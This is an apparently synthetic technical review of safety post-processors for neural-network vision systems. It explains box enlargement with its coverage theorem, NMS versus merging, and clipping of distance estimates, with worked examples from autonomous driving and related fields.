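# Post-processing neural network outputs to limit hazardous errors in safety-critical vision

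## What post-processing is and which errors are dangerous

In computer vision, post-processing turns the raw output of a neural network into something other software can use, such as a rectangle around a pedestrian or the distance to an obstacle. A safety post-processor is an extra, fixed step that then changes or rejects this output to limit hazardous errors, without retraining the network. Hazardous errors are those in the direction that can cause harm, such as placing an obstacle too far away or making it too small. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) proposed a safety post-processor for pedestrian detection that enlarges every box the detector draws. Any such step is safe only under some condition, and it is difficult to confirm while the system is running that the condition holds.

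### The path of one camera image

Autoware, an open-source platform for autonomous driving, has four stages: perception, planning, control and vehicle (Ishii, 2026, *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*). Perception builds a model of the surroundings from sensor data. The planner computes a trajectory from that model, and the controller converts the trajectory into steering angles and accelerations. The vehicle's position, heading and speed then feed back into perception.

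In perception, the network takes a camera image and outputs numbers for thousands of positions in it. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu et al., 2026) presents YOLO26, a detector with two output branches. One of them outputs four numbers for a box and one score per object class at each of 8,400 positions. Decoding converts these numbers into bounding boxes, which are rectangles with a class and a confidence, and the software drops boxes whose confidence is below a threshold. Some networks also produce a segmentation mask, the set of pixels the network assigns to an object or class.

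Decoding can introduce a hazardous error. Many earlier YOLO versions computed each side of a box from a fixed number of bins, and Jocher and colleagues calculate that this capped a box's width at about 960 pixels. A truck close ahead can be wider than that in an image 1,280 pixels wide, so its box would be too narrow.

Decoding usually leaves several boxes per object. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (Hosang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) explains that this happens because the detector scores each candidate independently. Two candidates that overlap strongly contain almost the same picture, so both score high. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the surplus boxes. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

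The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For example, if two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and one is shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 square pixels, so their IoU is 0.6.

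Now suppose these boxes belong to two people, one half hidden behind the other. With a threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes the second person's box as a duplicate of the first. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives 0.7 as a typical threshold for candidate regions. With that threshold, NMS keeps the second person's box, but it also keeps a true duplicate that is 8 pixels off, since its IoU is 0.67. Hosang and colleagues conclude that no single threshold avoids both mistakes in crowds.

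On average, the effect looks small. *Order Matters* (2026) reports that on CrowdHuman, a benchmark of crowded scenes, NMS with a threshold of 0.7 lowered average precision, a standard detection score, by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 typically raised it by 0.1 to 0.2. But average precision does not account for where the deleted people were standing, so a person in front of the car counts as much as one across the square.

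Most detectors built on convolutional networks still use NMS, according to Jocher and colleagues. YOLO26's default branch is trained to predict one box per object, so it does not need NMS, and it outputs at most 300 detections per image. The other branch uses NMS and is typically slightly more accurate. The export software automatically switches to this branch for hardware that cannot run the default one. Engineers who tune a safety post-processor on one branch's output therefore have to check which branch the vehicle runs.

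Cheng and colleagues place their safety post-processor directly after NMS. An earlier design, described in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020), replaced NMS itself and aimed to ensure that at least one output box contains the whole object. In *Unaligned but Safe*, Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022) show the same sequence, with the motion planner as the next step. They omit sensor fusion for simplicity but hold that the principle still applies when it is included.

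Real systems have a tracker between the detector and the planner, which joins the detections from successive images into one track per object. Autoware's perception stage, as *Txt2Sce* (2025) describes, tracks moving objects to predict their paths. The racing system in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) also combines separate detections from cameras, lidar and radar, and its tracker corrects for their delays. A tracker that blends a new box with a prediction from earlier images can move the edges of the box again, so a guarantee about the enlarged box applies to the box the planner receives only if the tracker preserves it.

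### Why accuracy and safety come apart

Developers measure a detector's accuracy against labels, which are annotations used in place of the object's true position or extent. These labels can be wrong. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the reference annotation as an approximation of a truth that is typically unknown, and notes that medical experts often disagree about where a structure's boundary lies.

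Even when the label is perfect, a box with a high IoU can be dangerous. Suppose a pedestrian's label measures 40 by 100 pixels. One detector draws a box of 30 by 100 pixels that lies inside the label but leaves out a strip on the right. The intersection is 3,000 pixels and the union 4,000, so the IoU is 0.75. Another detector draws a box of 80 by 120 pixels around the whole person. The intersection is 4,000 pixels and the union 9,600, so the IoU is 0.42. At the common threshold of 0.5, the first box counts as correct and the second as a failure. But if the pedestrian is 1.70 m tall, the missing strip is 17 cm wide, about the width of a shoulder, and a car that steers just past the first box on that side would hit the pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues make the same comparison with sketches and propose counting a detection as safe if the predicted box contains the labelled box. The Dice score,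 the usual overlap measure in medical imaging, does not solve the problem, because it increases with IoU and therefore ranks the two boxes in the same order.

Distance shows the asymmetry more plainly. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use a formula for the constant braking that a car needs to avoid an object ahead. For a stationary object it reads

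a = v² / (2(R − v·t)),

where v is the car's speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. A car at 10 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 s, 20 m from a stationary obstacle, needs 2.9 m/s². If the vision system places the obstacle at 25 m, the formula gives 2.3 m/s², and a car that brakes at this rate reaches the obstacle at 4.8 m/s, about 17 km/h. If the system places it at 15 m, the car brakes at 4.2 m/s² and stops 5 m short. Both estimates are wrong by 5 m. (The calculation supposes that no later image corrects the estimate. Usually one would.)

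Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, describe two predictions for a truck ahead. Both have the same IoU and position error, but one lies farther away than the truck and leaves its near end uncovered. They also warn that coverage in the image is not enough, because a box large enough to enclose the object in the camera's view can still be too far away. Such cases have led to safety-weighted metrics, which penalise errors on the near side of an object more heavily.

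Errors on the cautious side can cause harm too. In one recording that Kaul and colleagues analysed, a tracker kept a phantom object in front of the car for 19 seconds. By their measure of unwarranted braking, this amounts to a speed loss of about 26 km/h. Unnecessary hard braking can also surprise the driver behind. Across two driving datasets, Kaul and colleagues found that 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. These figures depend on the thresholds and come from recorded drives, where the car cannot react to the error.

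The judgment about the two pedestrian boxes depends on Cheng and colleagues' assumption that the planner keeps no buffer, treats the area outside a box as free space, and never enters a box. In practice, planners keep some distance from obstacles, as Schuster and colleagues observe, and a buffer wider than 17 cm would make the cut-off box harmless. But the buffer also has to absorb other errors. In Ishii's simulations, the Autoware vehicle reached its target points to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 m, so imprecise path-following alone can use up more of the buffer than the missing 17 cm would.

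Not every planner treats the edge of a box as a hard border. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two pipelines in closed loop, where the vehicle's own movements change what it meets next. The pipeline that passed perception uncertainty to the planner handled complex scenarios better. For a planner that uses this uncertainty, containment in a box is a cruder test of safety than it is for the buffer-free planner.

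### Four operations

Safety post-processors rely on four operations.

- Enlarging multiplies a box's width and height by a fixed factor about its centre. A car's detector leaves out a cyclist's elbow, and the larger box makes the car pass farther away.
- Clipping replaces an estimate outside an interval by the nearest end of that interval. A train's camera puts the buffer stop at 150 m, while the track map and the wheel sensors place it between 80 and 120 m, so the braking software uses 120.
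- Recomputing derives a quantity afresh from a segmentation mask and ignores the network's direct estimate of it. Software for CT scans adds up the volume of the pixels that a network has marked as tumour, slice by slice.
- Checking and rejecting discards an estimate whose parts contradict one another or known geometry. A landing system locates the four corners of a runway in the image, finds that no camera position could produce that shape from a runway of the published length and width, and throws the estimate away.

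Enlarging works only where one direction of error is comparatively harmless. For example, giving a cyclist too much room does little harm. But an aircraft on approach can land short of the runway if its position estimate errs one way, or overrun it if the estimate errs the other. Similarly, a tumour outline that guides radiation leaves diseased tissue untreated if it is too small and damages healthy tissue if it is too large. Rejection avoids choosing a direction, but it leaves the system without an estimate, so the pilot or another instrument must take over.

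### Missed and misplaced objects

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) distinguishes two failures of a collision-avoidance camera. In a false negative, the network does not recognise an object that is in the image. In an inaccurate localisation, the network recognises the object but draws a box that covers only part of it or none of it. A safety post-processor cannot correct a false negative, because all four operations (enlarging, clipping, recomputing and checking) need an existing estimate, and a missed object has none.

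Objects can go missing at any earlier step. The network may never give the object a usable score, or the confidence threshold may remove its box. Lowering the threshold recovers some of these objects but produces more phantoms. It also requires changing the ordinary processing, because a later step cannot restore boxes that the threshold has removed. NMS can also remove the box of a detected person, like the half-hidden pedestrian above. Enlarging the surviving box by a factor of 1.5 would widen it by 10 pixels on each side and happen to cover this person too, but the planner would still receive only one pedestrian and predict one path for the two of them.

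A tracker can bridge a gap of a few images by extrapolation, but not longer gaps. Kaul and colleagues describe a case in which the detector BEVFusion missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, even though it combines camera and lidar. This miss was survivable because the braking needed to avoid the vehicle peaked at 2.4 m/s², far below that of an emergency stop.

Test statistics do not always separate the two failures. An evaluation program counts an object as found only if a box matches its label closely enough, so it records a badly misplaced box as one missed object and one false detection. A box that does not overlap its object at all has an IoU of zero. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* notes that the theorem guaranteeing coverage after enlargement requires an IoU above zero, and concludes that a single detection channel with such a post-processor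 may not be enough for safety assurance.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof can establish that a post-processing step works in every case that meets its premises, including cases no one has photographed, but not how often those premises hold. A formal safety argument connects the proof or the measurements to a claim about what happens on the road or runway, and writing it out in logic can reveal a missing premise. Calibration sets a margin from held-out labelled data, and can show that the margin covers the label at a chosen average rate as long as new images resemble the held-out ones. Experiments on datasets measure how often a step removes hazardous errors and how much needless caution it adds, usually on recordings in which the vehicle cannot respond. Only tests of whole systems show how an error affects the vehicle's motion. Accidents reveal failures that the testers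 did not think of, but they are few and each has several causes.

Schuster and colleagues compared two enlargement factors, one measured on training images and one derived for the worst case. The measured factor was smaller, since the worst case may not occur in those images. It relies on new images being like the training images, while the derived factor relies instead on the IoU staying above a fixed minimum.

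A system can monitor some premises of this kind but not others. Ishii proved that a simplified model of Autoware's controller stays near its planned path, and checked recorded simulation runs for violations of the constraints that the proof assumes. This was possible because the constraints concern quantities the vehicle already measures or computes, such as its speed and its position relative to the next target point. A vehicle can't compute IoU on the road because the calculation requires a label, which isn't available there.

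## Proofs that an enlarged box covers the object

Schuster and colleagues proved how much a detector's box has to grow to cover the whole label, given a known minimum IoU between the two. The conference version of the proof is in *Formally Compensating Performance Limitations for Imprecise 2D Object Detection* (2022).

Schuster and colleagues started from a method proposed by Cheng and colleagues, who set out their safety argument in formal logic. For every box in the training images that cuts off part of a pedestrian's label, the method finds the smallest enlargement that would cover the label. It then enlarges all boxes by the largest width and height factors found. In Cheng and colleagues' example, one box needs 1.9 times its width, and another needs 1.8 times its width and 1.2 times its height, so the post-processor multiplies every width by 1.9 and every height by 1.2. If a box on the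 road is worse than any in the training images, the enlarged box still misses part of the pedestrian. Schuster and colleagues looked instead for the worst box that geometry allows.

### The enlargement theorem

Take two rectangles with sides parallel to the edges of the image, the label G and the predicted box P. The theorem states that if the IoU of P and G is at least α, where α is above 0 and at most 1, then the smallest factor by which P has to grow about its centre to cover G in every case is

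k = (2 − α)/α.

In the worst case, P lies inside G and has the same height and left edge, but is only α times as wide. The IoU is then α. If G is 1 unit wide, P reaches from 0 to α and its centre is at α/2. For P to reach the right edge of G, half its width must grow from α/2 to 1 − α/2. This is a factor of (2 − α)/α, so no smaller factor works in every case.

The rest of the proof shows that no other arrangement needs more. It uses the intersection of the two rectangles, I.

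1. The union of P and G is at least as large as G. So I covers at least a share α of G, and the area of G is at most 1/α times the area of I.
2. Let G be r times as wide as I and s times as tall. Then r·s is at most 1/α. Since I lies inside G, both r and s are at least 1, so neither can exceed 1/α.
3. Now consider the width alone. I needs the most enlargement when it touches one side of G, because the other side of G is then r − 1 widths of I away. Half the width of I has to grow from 1/2 to 1/2 + (r − 1), which is a factor of 2r − 1. This is at most 2/α − 1, the same as (2 − α)/α. The same holds for the height.
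4. Enlarging I by k therefore covers G. But the software doesn't know I and can only enlarge P. Since P contains I, the enlarged P also contains the enlarged I: the difference between their half-widths grows by the factor k, while the distance between their centres stays the same.

The 30-pixel-wide pedestrian box inside a 40-pixel-wide label is an example of the worst case. Its IoU was 0.75, so k is 1.25/0.75 = 1.67. The enlarged box is 50 pixels wide and ends exactly at the pedestrian's right edge.

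Other errors with the same IoU need much less enlargement. The table compares boxes with an IoU of 0.5. For the box shifted in both dimensions, the size of the shift comes from a formula in *Multi-view X-ray R-CNN* (2018), which assumes that a detector's errors are pure shifts of equal relative size in every dimension.

| Error of the box | Factor needed |
|---|---|
| Half as wide as the label, touching one side | 3.00 |
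| Half as wide as the label, centred | 2.00 |
| Right size, shifted sideways by a third of its width | 1.67 |
| Right shape and centre, 71% of the label's width and height | 1.41 |
| Right size, shifted by 18% both sideways and vertically | 1.37 |
| Twice the label's area, containing it | 1.00 |

Engineers could also add a fixed number of pixels to each side, but they can't derive that number from a minimum IoU, because a box half the right width can miss 20 pixels of a distant pedestrian or 400 pixels of a nearby truck. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), which sets its margins from data, warns that using the same margin for every box can make it far too large for small objects.

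### The cost of a large factor

At the common threshold of α = 0.5, k is 3, so the box becomes three times as wide and tall and covers nine times the area. At α = 0.9, k is 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22, and the area grows by about half.

Much of this area is wasted. A label twice as wide as the box can't also be taller, because the IoU would then fall below 0.5. But the post-processor has no information about which side is wrong, so it has to extend all four, and the corners of the enlarged box always lie outside the label.

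On a road with several lanes, a factor of 3 is hardly usable. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the camera car and a car in the next lane are each 1.8 m wide and centered in their lanes, and the detector has drawn its box perfectly. The enlarged box is 5.4 m wide and extends 0.1 m into the camera car's path, so a planner that never enters a box could not pass. With a factor of 1.22, the camera car would have 1.5 m of clearance from the box, compared with 1.7 m from the other car itself.

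Solving the formula for α gives

IoU = 2/(1 + k),

the lowest IoU at which a given factor is sufficient. A factor of 1.5, for example, requires an IoU of 0.8. If the planner in the lane example needs half a metre of free space beside the car, the factor can be at most 2.33, and the detector has to reach an IoU of 0.6 on every car. Schuster and colleagues propose using the inverse formula in this way to judge detectors.

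### Counting the planner's buffer

If the planner always keeps a buffer around boxes, the post-processor can enlarge them less. Let the planner add X metres on each side of a box that is W metres wide. The enlargement and the buffer together have to reach k times the original width, so the remaining factor is

k′ = k − 2X/W,

or 1 if this comes out below 1. A buffer helps least with wide objects, so Schuster and colleagues use the widest car that German traffic law allows, 7 m long and 2.5 m wide. If it stands at an angle so that the camera sees its full diagonal, it is √(7² + 2.5²) = 7.43 m wide. With a buffer of 50 cm on each side and α = 0.5, the factor falls only from 3 to 2.87. According to the formula, a buffer that replaces the enlargement altogether would have to be 7.43 m on each side. At α = 0.9, it would be about 0.82 m.

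These numbers are higher than necessary because W is the width of the predicted box, but the calculation uses the width of the car. In the worst case at α = 0.5, the box is 3.72 m wide, half the width of the car. The 50 cm buffer is then twice as large relative to W, and a factor of 2.73 is sufficient. The difference matters more for narrow objects. A box with an IoU of at least 0.5 leaves out at most half of the object's width on any side. For a pedestrian up to 1 m wide, that is at most 50 cm, which the buffer alone covers, whereas the formula with the pedestrian's width still gives a factor of 2.

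The reduced factor, unlike the full one, requires the network to get the class right. Suppose the network mistakes a 2.5 m cargo bike for a pedestrian and draws a box around the front half. Without enlargement, the box leaves out 1.25 m. The buffer covers 50 cm of that, so 75 cm of the bike remains uncovered. A factor of 3 would have covered the whole bike whatever the class.

The calculation also assumes that the road is flat and that the whole buffer is available for the detector's errors, although imprecise steering uses part of it.

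### Factors measured on simulated images

Schuster and colleagues also measured how much enlargement a real detector needs. They used YOLOv5s, a small detector, and images of street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. They had 820 images for training, 82 of which they set aside for validation, and 208 for testing. For the class "car", they compared the widths of the boxes and labels on training images. At each α, they included only boxes whose IoU was at least α.

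| Minimum IoU (α) | Proven factor | Largest measured factor | Mean measured factor | Mean plus six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.00 | 4.40 | 1.083 | 2.141 |
| 0.3 | 5.67 | 2.36 | 1.078 | 1.857 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.075 | 1.780 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.057 | 1.524 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.023 | 1.202 |

At α = 0.5, the average box had to become only 7.5 per cent wider to cover the object, while the proof requires 200 per cent. The gap arises because most boxes in these images had an IoU well above the minimum, and their errors rarely had the worst shape. The proof is not too cautious, since a smaller enlargement can fail in the worst case. At α = 0.8, the largest enlargement needed was 44 per cent, close to the proven 50 per cent.

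Ordinary occlusion can produce the worst shape. If a van hides the left half of a car, a detector may draw its box around only the visible half. If the label covers the whole car, the box has the label's height and right edge but only half its width.

The largest measured factor can depend on a single box, so it is not a bound. It was 2.36 at α = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but 4.40 at α = 0.1, so at least one box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.2 needed 4.4 times its width to cover its label. The software may have paired this box with the wrong car, which can easily happen at such a low overlap. Enlarging the box by 3, the proven factor for α = 0.5, would not have covered its label, because the proof only applies to boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5.

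A box that needs a larger factor than any measured before can turn up quickly. If 1,000 boxes come independently from the same source, each is equally likely to need the largest factor, so the 1,000th has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a new record. A detector that draws ten boxes per image at ten images a second produces 1,000 boxes in ten seconds. Successive images resemble each other, so records would come less often than this, but there would be many over months of driving. Conformal prediction uses the same kind of count to set a margin with a known average error rate. The measured factors also come from the detector's training images, where boxes usually fit better than on new ones.

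Adding standard deviations to the mean doesn't solve the problem either. At α = 0.5, the standard deviation was 0.118, so the largest factor lay ten standard deviations above the mean. Most factors lie close to 1 and a few are far larger, so they don't follow a bell curve, for which six standard deviations would cover all but about one box in a billion. Schuster and colleagues therefore cite Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. It guarantees only that fewer than 2.78 per cent of boxes, or one in 36, have factors more than six standard deviations from the mean, and only if the mean and standard deviation measured on the images are the true ones.

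Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for a newer detector. A tighter theorem is impossible if engineers know only the IoU. If they also knew, for instance, that a box never leaves out more than a tenth of the object's width on either side, a factor of 1.25 would be enough for the width. Schuster and colleagues mention a finer measure than IoU as future work.

### Merging boxes instead of deleting them

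Non-maximum suppression can undo a guarantee that a box covers the object, because it chooses boxes by their score, not by how well they cover the object. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* shows how this happens in PIXOR, a detector that uses lidar points seen from above. PIXOR divides the ground into cells of 40 by 40 cm. For each cell it outputs seven numbers: the probability that a vehicle is there, the sine and cosine of its heading, the offset to its centre in two directions, and the logarithms of its width and length. Because the cells are small, many produce a box for the same vehicle.

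For the area close to the car, Cheng changes the loss, which is the measure of the network's error that training tries to reduce. The loss for the cell at a vehicle's centre is now zero when the probability exceeds the threshold and each of the other six numbers is within a fixed tolerance of the label. He proves that if the loss is zero for an example, that cell's box covers the label once it is enlarged by a fixed margin. The margin has to allow for errors in position, size and heading. Heading error alone can require a much wider box. If the heading of a vehicle 6 m long and 2.5 m wide is off by 10°, the box must be 6·sin 10° + 2.5·cos 10° = 3.5 m wide, which is half a metre more on each side.

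The proof applies to the box from the cell at the vehicle's centre, but a neighbouring cell's box may have a higher probability. Suppose a vehicle extends from 0 to 4.5 m along the road, with 0 at the end nearest the camera car. The guaranteed box, including its margin, extends from −0.1 to 4.6 m and has a probability of 0.85. A neighbouring cell's box extends from 0.4 to 4.7 m and has a probability of 0.90. Suppression keeps the second box and deletes the first as a duplicate, which leaves the nearest 40 cm of the vehicle uncovered.

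Cheng's alternative, non-max-inclusion, begins in the same way, by discarding boxes below the probability threshold, taking the most probable of the rest and gathering all the boxes that overlap it strongly. But it then outputs one box that contains all of them, here from −0.1 to 4.7 m, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes until none are left. Every box above the threshold, including the one with the guarantee, ends up inside some output box, so one of the output boxes contains the vehicle.

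Other ways of combining boxes don't preserve the guarantee. *OBBStacking* (2022) describes two of them. Soft-NMS keeps all the boxes but lowers the scores of the overlapping ones, so a later score threshold can still remove the box needed to cover the object. Weighted boxes fusion averages the boxes' positions and sizes. In the example, the averaged box begins at about 0.15 m, leaving that much of the vehicle uncovered.

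Merging also relaxes the condition of the enlargement theorem. At least one of the candidate boxes above the threshold needs an IoU of at least α, whereas with suppression the surviving box itself must have it. The boxes can be merged before or after they are enlarged, because a box that contains another still contains it after both have grown by the same factor.

The drawback is again a larger box. In a first trial on KITTI, a driving dataset, Cheng found that up to 20 boxes could belong to one vehicle, and that the merged box could be 60 per cent wider and 30 per cent longer than the most probable one. The box for a car 1.8 m wide would then be 2.9 m wide, before any margin for the tolerances. Part of the increase comes from the prototype, which Cheng calls non-optimal. It enlarges the box in steps of 10 per cent in width and 5 per cent in length until everything fits, so a box that is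 only too narrow also becomes longer.

However, merging doesn't restore the number of objects. If the threshold is 0.5 and two pedestrians' boxes have an IoU of 0.6, the planner still receives them as one object.

Cheng's guarantee applies to labelled training examples with zero loss. He extends it to new inputs that are close to such an example. If every value that the first part of the network passes on is within a set amount of the corresponding value for the example, the new box also stays within the tolerances. A vehicle could check this while driving, because the check only compares these values with stored ones and needs no label. But the amount in his experiment was 0.001, and a new street scene would seldom be that close to a training image. The margin can also be fixed in advance if no predicted vehicle is longer than 6 m or wider than 2.5 m. This condition is easier to monitor,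 and Cheng requires the system to watch for predictions that exceed these limits.

The more recent *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) also keeps several boxes but uses data to choose how many. It starts from up to 100 boxes that the detector YOLOv11n outputs for a class and keeps enough of the highest-scoring ones that at least one covers a preset share of the label. The method is designed to keep the list short and the total area small.

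### When the conditions fail

A vehicle on the road has no labelled boxes to compare its detections with, so evidence that the IoU stays above α has to come from earlier tests. These tests can show how often a detector reaches α, but the theorem requires it to reach α for every object. *VerifIoU* (2024) examines how robust the IoU is to perturbations of the input image. This provides more information than a single test on the unchanged image, but still requires a labelled box for each image.

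The minimum IoU can also change when engineers move the trained network to the onboard computer, because the boxes may differ slightly there. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) derives how far the IoU can fall, so engineers can allow for the loss in advance. Suppose a label is 100 pixels wide, and the trained network's box starts at the same edge and is 90 pixels wide. If the onboard version can be off by 2 pixels, the IoU can fall from 0.90 to 0.88, and the required factor rises from 1.22 to 1.27.

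Errors in the labels are harder to allow for. The theorem guarantees that the enlarged box covers the label, not the object. If the annotators marked only the visible half of a car behind a van, a box can have a perfect IoU with the label and still leave out the hidden half.

As the IoU approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. *VerifIoU* illustrates IoU with two boxes of areas 6 and 9 that share an area of 1. Their IoU is 1/14, and the theorem would require a factor of 27. No factor can guarantee that the enlarged box covers the object if the original box doesn't touch it or if there is no box.

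Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, point out that detectors give no probability that an area without boxes is empty, even when their box scores are well calibrated. Enlarging the boxes of detected objects to cover missed ones is not a reliable remedy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study of railway signals in which this approach could not meet its error target for two of three pretrained detectors, because it fails on images with no detections. *Statistical Guarantees for Safe 2D Object Detection Post-processing* (2023), a later paper by three of the four people who proved the theorem, bases its guarantees on data, using conformal prediction to limit the rate of both missed objects and badly placed boxes.

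Coverage in the image doesn't guarantee a safe distance either. With a typical camera, a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall at a distance of 20 m takes up 90 by 75 pixels. A predicted car 3 m wide and 2.25 m tall at 30 m takes up 100 by 75 pixels and can cover it completely, but the planner would then overestimate the room to brake by 10 m. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds conditions in the view from above. The nearest corner of the predicted box must be no farther away than that of the labeled box, and the sides of the two boxes that face the self-driving car must not cross.

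Enlarging the image box does not change the estimated distance if a separate network estimates it. Some systems, however, calculate distance from the lower edge of the box, assuming a flat road. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road, enlarging the box of the same car by a factor of 3 lowers that edge enough to reduce the calculated distance from 20 m to 10 m. This error is on the cautious side, but it could make the vehicle with the camera brake unnecessarily.

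Applying the theorem to cuboids on the road instead of rectangles in the image would deal with distance directly, but Schuster and colleagues leave this for later work. The four steps of the proof carry over, with the same factor, if the predicted and labelled cuboids point in the same direction. If their headings differ, the intersection is no longer a box and the proof doesn't apply. Even when the headings match, the volume grows 27-fold at α = 0.5, and the box of a car 4.5 m long extends 4.5 m beyond its rear bumper, which would make it impossible to queue behind the car in traffic. A given IoU is also harder to reach in three dimensions. According to *Multi-view X-ray R-CNN*, shifts that leave an IoU of 0.5 in an image leave only 0.374 for cuboids, and at that value the factor is 4.35.

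There is some evidence that coverage and distance together matter for collisions. Liao and colleagues (2026) correlated several detector scores with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. The correlation was 0.70 for mean average precision and 0.81 for the standard score of the nuScenes driving dataset. It rose to 0.93 when they combined the nuScenes score with a measure of whether boxes cover the object and are no farther away than it is. These figures compare whole detectors, so they can't be used to determine how much coverage is enough to prevent a given collision.

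Liao and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that a sequence of cautious boxes can still mislead a planner, because the tracker calculates speed from successive positions. Suppose an obstacle stands still at the 20 m mark. The vision system places it at 15 m and, a tenth of a second later, at 15.5 m. Both estimates are cautious because they place the obstacle closer than it is, but from them the tracker would calculate that it is moving away at 5 m/s. A planner that relies on this speed would expect the obstacle to be past the 25 m mark two seconds later.

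## Clipping an estimate to a range that contains the true value

Enlarging a box does not establish how far away the object is. If a network estimates the distance as a single number, a safety post-processor can clip that number to a range. Engineers usually define the tolerable error relative to the true value, for example "at most 4 m from the true distance". The post-processor can't clip to that range because it doesn't know the true distance, so it needs a range from another source, such as a physical limit, a second sensor or a geometric model of the scene.

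### What clipping guarantees

Let x be the true distance, y the network's estimate and [l, u] the range. Suppose that x lies in the range.

1. If y also lies in the range, clipping leaves it unchanged, and the error stays the same.
2. If y is greater than u, clipping outputs u. Since x ≤ u < y, u is closer to x than y was.
3. If y is less than l, clipping outputs l, which is closer to x for the same reason.

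Clipping never increases the error. The clipped estimate and the true distance both lie between l and u, so the remaining error is at most u − l.

If the true distance lies outside the range, clipping can create an error. Suppose the range is 26 to 34 m, but the obstacle is 15 m away and the network correctly outputs 15 m. Clipping raises this to 26 m, so the planner overestimates the clear road ahead by 11 m. Clipping never adds more error than the gap between the true distance and the nearest end of the range, so it adds little error when the range narrowly misses the true distance.

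Clipping also hides evidence of an error. Before clipping, the network's estimate of 15 m contradicts the lower limit of 26 m, so at least one of them must be wrong. After clipping, the planner receives 26 m, which is within the range and shows no sign of the conflict. Software can preserve the evidence by sending a warning with the clipped value, or it can reject the estimate, as integrity checks do.

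Clipping can also cause tracking errors. If the network outputs distances of 45, 44 and 43 m in successive images while the upper limit stays at 34 m, the tracker receives 34 m three times. It would then calculate that the car is not getting closer to the obstacle.

### Choosing a value from the range

Suppose the network estimates that an obstacle is 45 m away, and an independent estimate puts it at 30 ± 4 m. Clipping reduces the network's output to 34 m, the top of that range. If the obstacle is at 26 m, the clipped output is still 8 m too high. By the braking formula that Kaul and colleagues use, a car travelling at 10 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 s would then brake at 1.6 m/s². Unless a later image corrected the estimate, the car would hit the obstacle at 18 km/h, compared with 24 km/h without clipping.

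Reporting the lower end, 26 m, instead cannot overstate the distance if the range contains the true value, but it can make the car brake harder than necessary. If the obstacle is at 34 m, the car brakes at 2.2 m/s² instead of 1.6 and stops 8 m short of it. Always reporting the lower end would also make the network unnecessary, because its output would no longer affect the result.

The table compares four rules for the same range. The last column assumes that the range contains the true distance.

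| Rule | Output if the network gives 45 m | 33 m | 20 m | Greatest overstatement after an estimate of 45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at both ends | 34 m | 33 m | 26 m | 8 m |
| Clip at the upper end only | 34 m | 33 m | 20 m | 8 m |
| Replace estimates outside the range by its centre | 30 m | 33 m | 30 m | 4 m |
| Always report the lower end | 26 m | 26 m | 26 m | 0 m |

For obstacles ahead, clipping only at the upper end of the range is usually safer than clipping at both ends. It avoids raising low estimates, which would make the car less cautious, and it requires only the upper end to be correct.

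Replacing an estimate outside the range with the centre of the range halves the greatest possible error compared with clipping, but it can make a good estimate worse. If the obstacle is at 34 m and the network outputs 35 m, clipping removes the error, while the centre is 4 m off. The output also jumps from 34 to 30 m when the network's estimate moves from 34.0 to 34.1 m, and a tracker that receives ten estimates a second would calculate that the obstacle is approaching at 40 m/s.

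If the obstacle is at 26 m, an estimate of 33 m overstates the distance by 7 m, and only the last rule changes that estimate. Reducing such errors while still using the network's estimate requires a narrower range.

### Where the range comes from

The true value rarely falls outside physical limits, but these limits are often too wide to help. If two cars approach each other, neither faster than 108 km/h, and the camera takes an image every tenth of a second, the distance between them can't shrink by more than 6 m from one image to the next. But this kind of range is calculated from the previous estimate, so if that estimate was wrong, clipping limits how much the next one can correct it.

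A second sensor gives a narrower range, but a stated accuracy of "give or take 4 m" is rarely a hard limit. If the sensor's errors follow a bell curve and 4 m is two standard deviations, about one true distance in 22 lies outside the range. With ten independent measurements a second, that happens roughly every two seconds. The range also goes out of date. If the car approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s, a measurement half a second old puts the upper end 5 m too far away.

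Geometric models can share the network's errors. The flat-road calculation relies on the height in the image at which the obstacle touches the ground. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) showed that the depth network MonoDepth relies on the same cue. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street images and varied the cars' size and vertical position separately. When only the size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same. The vertical position gives the right distance only if the camera's tilt is known, and MonoDepth corrected for only 60 to 71 per cent of a change in tilt.

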